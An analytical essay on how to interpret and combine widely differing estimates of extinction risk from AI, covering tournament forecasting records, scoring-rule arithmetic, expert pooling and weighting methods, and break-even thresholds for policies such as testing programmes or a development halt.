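Economists and meteorologists learned how the spread of forecasts relates to their error by comparing many cases with their outcomes. AI extinction is a single case with no outcome yet, so nobody can calculate a spread-skill ratio for it or correct the spread if it is too narrow. We also can't say whether the spread is unusually large for questions of this kind, because there are hardly any others.

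In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and domain experts nearly agreed about the risk of extinction from natural causes but not from AI. This fits the idea that people disagree more where evidence is scarcer, but neither question has an outcome that would show how large the errors are.

For a survey to work like a weather ensemble, the right probability of AI extinction would have to behave like one more answer, and that condition is also hard to meet. If it were met, the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers would typically be off by about 23 percentage points, the standard deviation of the answers. Meteorologists design an ensemble to cover the possible values, but no one designed the researchers' opinions to do that. If a whole profession shares a mistaken assumption, the right value could lie far from most of its answers.

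Another difference is that an inflation forecast is the same kind of quantity as the inflation rate it predicts, whereas a probability of extinction is already a statement of uncertainty. If everyone says 50%, they agree perfectly but are as uncertain as possible about whether extinction will happen. If half say 0.1% and half say 1%, their estimates differ tenfold, but all of them are fairly confident that humanity will survive. The economic studies compare disagreement with uncertainty about an outcome, so they don't show how uncertain a person should be about a probability.

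### The first 38 answers from the XPT

A forecasting record can also help show whom to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-range questions had known answers, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of them. The 38 covered AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The analysis counts 172 questions in all, apparently by treating the parts and dates of the original 59 separately.

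Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

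Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
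| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For each of the four results, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. The combined ratio could be as low as 3 or 4, because all four results depend on the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, and someone who missed that would have been wrong four times because of one mistake. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

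On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The sceptics' habit of assuming slow change has hurt their accuracy on AI so far. But correcting it would close only part of the gap between the two groups' extinction estimates, which still differed about sixfold in the 2022 survey, where both groups were told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070.

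The typical individual also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm would also predict every year that humanity will survive, and it would be right until an extinction happened, without giving any warning of it. Success on such questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at judging extinction risk.

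The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend.

### Accuracy and views on extinction

The institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, participants who did well under reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately people predict other participants' answers, tended to give lower risk estimates.

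A correlation near zero may also mean that the test was too weak to detect a real one. Luck affects every answer, so thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and this noise makes any real correlation look smaller. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. The data are therefore evidence against a strong link in either direction, but the test could easily have missed a modest one.

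More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour; if he doesn't, it will be 99/91, or about 1.1, in the superforecasters' favour. The result will therefore be little evidence of which group forecasts better unless he affirms it, which both groups considered unlikely.

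### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no realistic record could expose a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They base this on a thought experiment in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, in which two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of a better average score.

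The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor put it at about a hundred million under the log score (the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened) and a trillion under the Brier score (the squared error).

F and G differ only on events with a true probability P below 1%, which are one event in a hundred. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. On such an event, G's expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (ε − P)². Adding this up over all values of P from 0 to ε gives F's average advantage per forecast:

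∫ (ε − P)² dP = ε³/3 = 0.00000033

Under the log score, the same calculation gives about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

These advantages are tiny compared with the effects of luck. Even a perfect forecaster's score on a single event has a variance of 0.039 under the Brier rule and 0.25 under the log rule. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast "two different sets of events", so each has separate luck, and the variance of the difference between their scores is twice as large. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the average advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference. The number of forecasts each must make is therefore:

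N = 1.645² × variance of the difference / advantage²

This gives about 2 billion forecasts under the log score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they left out the constants and kept only the powers of ε (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶).

### What changes if both forecast the same events

A comparison of two forecasters is fairest when both answer the same questions, as many people do in the XPT and on sites such as Metaculus. If F and G do so, their scores are identical on 99% of the events and can differ only on those with a chance below 1%. Luck on the other 99% therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

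When such an event does not happen, F gains a minute amount. When it does happen, which has probability P, G scores better because 1% was closer to the outcome. Under the Brier rule, G's gain is then about 2(ε − P). These rare gains produce nearly all the variance of the difference:

- **Brier score:** ∫ P × 4(ε − P)² dP = ε⁴/3
- **Log score:** ∫ P × (ln(P/ε))² dP = ε²/4

Putting these variances into the formula for N gives 1.645² × 3/ε² for the Brier score and 1.645² × 4/ε² for the log score.

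| Forecasts each must make | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

The correction cuts the number of questions needed to about 100,000 under both scoring rules, a reduction by a factor of about 20,000 for the log score and more than 20 million for the Brier score. A set of 100,000 questions would include about 1,000 events with a true chance below 1%. About five of them would happen, whereas G's forecasts would imply ten. Under either rule, the comparison in effect depends on whether the count is closer to five or to ten.

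A hundred thousand forecasts is still far more than any individual has on record, and making that many would take 27 years at ten a day. Adding more forecasters wouldn't help, because the test depends on the number of events, and the XPT has so far supplied 38. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about existing records, though their figures greatly exaggerate how hard the problem is in principle.

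The number of questions needed falls much further if researchers ask only about rare events. The 99,000 or so questions on which F and G agree contribute nothing, so about 1,000 well-chosen ones would be enough. Fewer questions are needed when the disagreement is larger. Suppose one person gives each of a series of independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a chance of one in a million. If none of the first 300 happens, the likelihood ratio is about 20 in favour of the lower number, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If the 1% figure is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, which would be strong evidence against the lower number. A few hundred questions could therefore reveal that someone habitually overestimates or underestimates small probabilities.

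To test two forecasters who disagree widely, researchers would need several hundred independent events that the two judge just as differently and that resolve within a few years. No one has run such a test on AI forecasters, although the Forecasting Research Institute lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among its current projects.

Scoring rules might push small estimates upward. Under the log score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will therefore choose the higher end, though they specify in a footnote that the best choice is the mean of the range. If someone thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. That is the correct probability for a person with those beliefs, but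 readers may mistake it for a confident estimate. The incentive can't directly explain the XPT's extinction estimates, because no money depended on them.

Testing a forecaster on hundreds of rare events, such as earthquakes, bank failures or coups, could rule out a general tendency to exaggerate or dismiss small risks. But a forecaster who passed might still misjudge the risk of extinction from AI, because skill at forecasting familiar kinds of events may not carry over to one that has never happened.

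## What can be drawn from a wide range of estimates

Nobody has yet tested AI forecasters on enough rare events to show whose estimates to trust, so anyone using them has to consider the whole range. Suppose a government minister asks five advisers for the probability of AI extinction and gets the five figures used earlier: 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% and 50%. The minister could ignore them, combine them into one number, or look for a policy that makes sense across the range. Ignoring them is right only if they contain no information.

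### A test for information

An estimate is evidence about a risk if the person giving it would probably have given a different one had the risk been much higher or lower. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct on some days, but its readings are not evidence about the temperature, because a reading of 20 is equally likely at any temperature (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Suppose the minister knows that the evidence, properly understood, supports either 0.1% or 10%, but doesn't know which. The five advisers could belong to any of three groups. Guessers pick numbers without looking at the evidence. Biased readers look at the evidence but all overstate the odds tenfold, perhaps because they trained in the same place. The third group has real evidence and no shared bias, but the evidence is so scarce that each member makes a large error of their own.

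| Group | Typical answer if 0.1% is right | Typical answer if 10% is right | What the five answers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessers | 1.7% | 1.7% | nothing (ratio of 1) |
| Biased readers | 1% | 53% | ratio of 69 in favour of 0.1% |
| Readers of scarce evidence | 0.1% | 10% | ratio of 3.4 in favour of 10% |

These ratios depend on the assumption that individual answers scatter independently around the typical answer in a bell curve on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37, the same as that of the five estimates. For the third group, the average of the five log-odds is −1.75, which is 1.25 away from the log-odds of 0.1% and 0.80 away from those of 10%. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then (1.25² − 0.80²) × 5 / (2 × 1.37²), or about 1.2, so the ratio is 3.4.

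The spread is identical in all three cases, so the minister can't use it to work out which group the advisers belong to. The biased readers are the most informative, provided the minister can correct for their bias, as with a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high.

An unknown bias lowers the ratio much more. If the third group might share a bias of around a factor of ten in either direction, the ratio falls from 3.4 to 1.4. Asking more people hardly helps, because they would share the bias too. Even thousands of answers with the same average would raise the ratio to only 1.6. If the errors were fully independent, fifty answers would give a ratio of more than 100,000.

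Real forecasters of AI extinction don't seem to be purely guessing. Experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction was far less likely from natural causes than from AI, and experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave higher risks when they assumed faster progress. But the median risk estimate in the surveys of AI researchers stayed the same while their timelines shortened sharply, which is odd if they were working out the risk from the evidence.

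Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for AI as Normal Technology, give several reasons to suspect that the estimates share an upward bias. Many people become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. But people who build AI systems for a living have a motive to think them safe, which creates pressure toward lower estimates. Nobody has measured the net effect. The estimates probably contain some information, but far less than thousands of independent answers would.

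### Three ways to combine five estimates

The mean of the five estimates is 13.1% and the median is 3%. The geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability, is 1.7%. The minister can therefore get numbers almost eight times apart from the same five estimates, depending only on the method used to combine them.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
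|---|---|---|---|
| The five estimates | 13.1% | 3% | 1.7% |
| If the lowest were one in a trillion | 13.1% | 3% | 0.04% |
| If the adviser who said 50% dropped out | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| After correcting a tenfold overstatement of the odds by everyone | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer and the geometric mean on the lowest. The median is less sensitive to both, but it would stay at 3% even if the two most worried advisers both said 99%. The last row shows that none of these methods removes a shared bias. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to surveys that report only a combined figure, which they think policymakers should ignore.

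The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean. If one of the five advisers has judged the evidence well and the others add nothing, but the minister doesn't know which one it is, each estimate has a one-in-five chance of being the good one, so the probability of extinction is the mean. The mean also limits how much one unreliable person can distort the result by giving an absurdly small number. And it usually suits decisions, because removing a 10% risk is worth ten times as much effort as removing a 1% risk.

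The post also shows that the geometric mean can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%. One commenter suggested rescaling the results to total 100%. But then A would get 32.5% if the experts were asked only about A, and 33.3% if they were asked about all three, without any new information.

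Another commenter used a lottery to argue against relying on the mean. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. A reply gave an example with the same numbers in which the tenth person has the better estimate. Someone asks ten people how likely they are to catch a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason that any given sequence is rare and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. You can't tell from the numbers alone whether an outlier is mistaken or better informed than the others.

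The geometric mean has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same result whether the minister pools the advisers' estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose something alarming happens, and all five advisers agree that it multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. With the geometric mean, the minister gets 15% either way. With the mean, pooling first gives 60% and updating first gives 35%.

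But that mismatch arises because the minister keeps the same weights after the news. The adviser who said 50% expected alarming news more than the others did, so the minister should trust that adviser more when it comes. If the minister changes the weights in proportion to how strongly each adviser expected the news, the mean gives 60% in either order. The geometric mean gives the same answer in either order only if the minister's trust in the advisers doesn't depend on how well they predicted the news.

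Commenters on the post report that the geometric mean and the median consistently beat the arithmetic mean on ordinary yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. One of them ran a simulation in which experts see the same developing story at different, unknown times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. Whether this applies to AI extinction depends on why the lowest estimates are so low. An expert may say 0.01% because they know more, or because they started from a lower prior.

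The right combined estimate sometimes lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. Suppose two experts both start at 50% on a claim, find independent evidence against it, and end at 25%. Each expert's evidence counts 3 to 1 against the claim, so together it counts 9 to 1 against, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25% on independent evidence, the combined estimate should be 50%. All three pooling methods would give 25% in both cases. To do better, the minister would need to know where the advisers started and how much of their evidence overlaps, and surveys of AI risk don't include those questions.

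The mean is probably the minister's most sensible choice of the three if the advisers hold rival views of how the world works, as the two camps did in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament. But 10 of its 13.1 percentage points come from the person who said 50%, so the minister should examine that person's reasons more carefully than anyone else's before using it.

### Weighting experts by tested performance

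All three methods treat the advisers as equals. The statistician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, often called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works:

1. Analysts write calibration questions, usually about ten, on quantities from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.
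2. For each quantity, every expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The analysts calculate how surprising the expert's misses would be if the ranges were honest. With ten questions, an expert should miss about one. The chance of missing three or more is 7%, and the chance of missing five or more is 0.2%. A low figure means poor statistical accuracy.
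4. They also score how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could hit every target by giving uselessly wide ones.
5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight at all.

In 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 5% for statistical accuracy, and about a third scored below 0.01%. In a study of invasive species in North America's Great Lakes, analysts weighted nine specialists by their performance on thirteen calibration questions, and only two of the specialists received any weight. The group's statistical accuracy was 92.8% with these weights and 4.4% when all nine counted equally. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

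*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts. They set performance weights using 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. To check whether some experts had just been lucky, they also shuffled answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

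These results come from the method's inventor and his collaborators. Their tests are limited to calibration questions, because the quantities the studies were meant to estimate seldom become known. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that a true test on new outcomes is rarely possible.

Colson and Cooke also found that simpler ways of choosing which experts to trust did badly. When experts rated one another, their ratings correlated with experience and publications but not with performance on the questions. Weighting experts by their citations could produce combined estimates with unacceptably low accuracy. This research therefore gives a minister little reason to put extra weight on the views of the most famous AI researchers.

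Cooke's method would probably not settle the dispute about AI extinction. Analysts could write calibration questions about test results, computing costs or security incidents, and the method would give more weight to people who know the limits of their knowledge of AI. But it works only if performance on the calibration questions is a fair sign of ability on the main one, and even the most relevant calibration questions would be very far from extinction. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk, so weighting the participants by that accuracy would probably not have moved the combined estimate much.

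Colson and Cooke also set limits on when to use expert judgment. The ideal subject is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle but not in practice. They warn that when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, predictive expertise may not exist. Extinction from AI depends on how companies and governments behave over decades. Expert judgment looks better suited to narrower questions, such as how often a given kind of system will evade a given safeguard.

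### Risks that depend on several steps

Some analysts think the mean is misleading whenever estimates span orders of magnitude, especially if catastrophe requires several things to happen in turn. Suppose it requires three steps: companies build AI that can overpower humanity, they fail to align it, and nobody stops it in time. An optimist thinks each step has a 5% chance if the earlier ones have happened, and a pessimist thinks each has a 90% chance. Their estimates of the overall risk are then 0.0125% and 72.9%.

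Now suppose that either person could be right about each step, independently of the other steps. There are eight equally likely combinations.

| Steps on which the pessimist is right | Combinations | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0125% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.225% |
| 2 | 3 | 4.05% |
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |

The mean risk across the eight combinations is 10.7%, but the risk is below 5% in seven of them and below 0.3% in four. A low probability at any one step keeps the product low, because the probabilities at the other steps can't exceed 100%. The analysts conclude that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that a forecast of 10.7% doesn't show this.

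The arithmetic is correct, but someone who believed the table and had to bet once on extinction should still use 10.7%. A one-in-eight chance that the risk is 72.9% contributes 9.1 percentage points of that figure. Similarly, someone who picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin should give heads 50%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A person who is optimistic about alignment is often optimistic about stopping a dangerous system too, and for related reasons. If one of the two people is right about every step, the risk is one of their two overall estimates, which average 36.5%. The result also depends on the assumption that extinction requires all three steps. If AI could instead cause extinction by any of several routes, safety would require blocking every route, and uncertainty about each would tend to raise the overall risk.

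The argument is more convincing as advice about research. When a risk is probably tiny but possibly enormous, finding out which it is could be very valuable. Drastic measures might be necessary if the risk is enormous but wasteful in most other cases. Readers can't tell this from a single figure of 10.7%.

### How much evidence is behind a number

A single figure also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose you have watched one coin land 10,000 times, with heads about half the time. You have never seen a second coin land, and it could favour either side to any degree. You might give each coin a 50% chance of landing heads on its next flip. If both then land heads five times in a row, your estimate for the first coin should hardly move. Your estimate for the second should rise to 6/7, or about 86%, if you began by considering every possible bias equally likely.

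The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in 1921. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it adds to what he called the weight of the evidence. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that weight is reflected in how stable a probability remains when new data arrive. This is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness, one of the three parts of confidence they identify.

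The two coins are equally good for a single bet on the next flip, but the difference between them matters if you can learn something first. Suppose you win $100 for calling a flip correctly. Watching a practice flip of the familiar coin doesn't improve your chances. With the unknown coin, you can call whatever the practice flip showed and be right two-thirds of the time instead of half, so watching it is worth about $17. When a probability rests on little evidence, there is more reason to look for further evidence before doing anything irreversible, as long as useful evidence will come in time.

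Stable estimates of AI extinction risk might not be well supported. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hardly any available evidence could move people's estimates far, which makes the estimates seem as stable as the 50% chance of heads for a familiar coin that has been flipped many times. But an estimate can stay the same because a lot of evidence supports it or because nobody is getting new evidence. For example, the estimate for an unknown coin would also stay at 50% if the coin were locked in a drawer where nobody could flip it.

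The spread of opinion doesn't show how much evidence is behind each estimate either, since five people who had never seen the second coin might all say 50%. Asking each adviser what evidence would make them double or halve their estimate would reveal more about this than comparing the five estimates with each other.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

Joyce and others go further and argue that scarce evidence often doesn't justify any exact probability. For the unknown coin, they would use a set of probabilities, perhaps everything from 10% to 90%. A forecaster could report "between 0.1% and 12%" for AI extinction and decline to name a best guess. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. No later measurement will show which probability in the range was right, whereas next year's inflation can be measured and compared with a forecaster's 90% range.

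Adam Elga, who also defends giving equal weight to one's peers, objects that such ranges guide choices badly. He imagines two bets on some claim, offered one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so a sensible person who knows that both are coming would not refuse both. Bet A is favourable if the claim's probability is below 60%, and bet B is favourable if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will find at least one of them favourable. But someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% can't say that either bet is favourable, since each is good at one end of the range and bad at the other. That person seems free to refuse A and then B, and so miss a certain gain of $5.

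Defenders of ranges reply that the person should judge whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both at every probability in the range, so the range rules out the plan of refusing both. Elga answers that someone who has already refused A faces the same choice about B as someone who was never offered A, so it would be strange for the past refusal to make a difference. Defenders have to accept either that it does or that people should stick to plans. Sticking to a plan is an ordinary requirement for a government that makes many related decisions over the years, so the objection is weaker in that case.

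A more practical difficulty is deciding where to get the range. The experts' range, which the minister would report as "0.01% to 50%", isn't necessarily the range that the evidence allows. The language models that Kauk questioned gave a much narrower range than the AI researchers did. Both groups relied largely on public evidence, so at least one of the two ranges doesn't match what that evidence supports.

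The range of experts' estimates can be wider than the evidence justifies, because some people answer carelessly or reason badly. It can also be too narrow if everyone overlooks the same consideration. Finding the range that the evidence justifies means going through the arguments and asking which estimates a careful person could defend. This also takes judgment, but it makes people give reasons for including or excluding an estimate.

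### A decision with a threshold

A wide range is often less of an obstacle than it seems, because many decisions come out the same everywhere in it. A measure is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above a break-even point:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × value of what would be lost)

Suppose the minister values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, well below the figures American agencies use, and ignores future generations. Extinction would then be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Two hypothetical measures would each remove a tenth of the risk.

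The first is a programme of safety tests and incident reports that costs $1 billion. Its break-even probability is $1 billion divided by $800 trillion, or 0.000125%. All five advisers' estimates are far above that, so the minister can approve the programme without deciding who is right or doing more research to narrow the range.

The second is a long international halt to the most advanced AI development, at a cost of $50 trillion in lost growth. Its break-even probability is 6.25%. The advisers who said 12% and 50% should support it, and the other three should oppose it. The mean of 13.1% is above the break-even probability, while the median and the geometric mean are below it, so the choice of pooling method can reverse the decision. Learning whether the right value is above or below 6.25% would help with this decision, but learning whether it is 0.01% or 0.4% would not change it.

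The other inputs matter as much as the probability. If the minister values a life at $10 million, the break-even point for the halt falls to 0.6%, and the adviser who said 3% should now support it. If the halt would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point rises to 62.5%, and nobody should support it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, no estimate of extinction, however high, could justify the halt on these grounds.

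Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies should suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The testing programme meets this standard, at least if "negligible" means the lowest of the five estimates. The halt does not, since at an estimate of 0.01% it would cost $50 trillion and bring only $80 billion of benefit.

One of their readers wanted the same test applied to high estimates. At 50%, the testing programme is still worth having, but a government that did only the testing would give up a halt worth $400 trillion to save $50 trillion. Requiring a policy to suit every estimate therefore can't settle whether to halt, because halting fails at the lowest estimates and not halting fails at the highest.

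One way to choose is to make the worst possible mistake as small as possible. If the right value is 0.01%, imposing the halt wastes almost $50 trillion. If it is 50%, refusing the halt forgoes a net benefit of $350 trillion. Refusing is the worse mistake, so this rule favours the halt. But without the adviser who said 50%, the highest estimate is 12%, and refusing the halt at that value forgoes only $46 trillion. Imposing the halt is then the worse mistake, so the rule favours refusing it.

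The decision therefore depends on whether 50% is an estimate the evidence allows or just one that somebody holds. The two sides in the dispute over the burden of proof will disagree about whether the minister needs good grounds to include 50% or to exclude it. Until one side provides those grounds, the minister can still pay for cheap preparations that would make a later halt quicker and less costly to impose, such as agreed ways to check that other countries are complying. Advisers at both ends of the range could support that, although the one who said 50% would have reason to worry that the danger might arrive before a halt is imposed.
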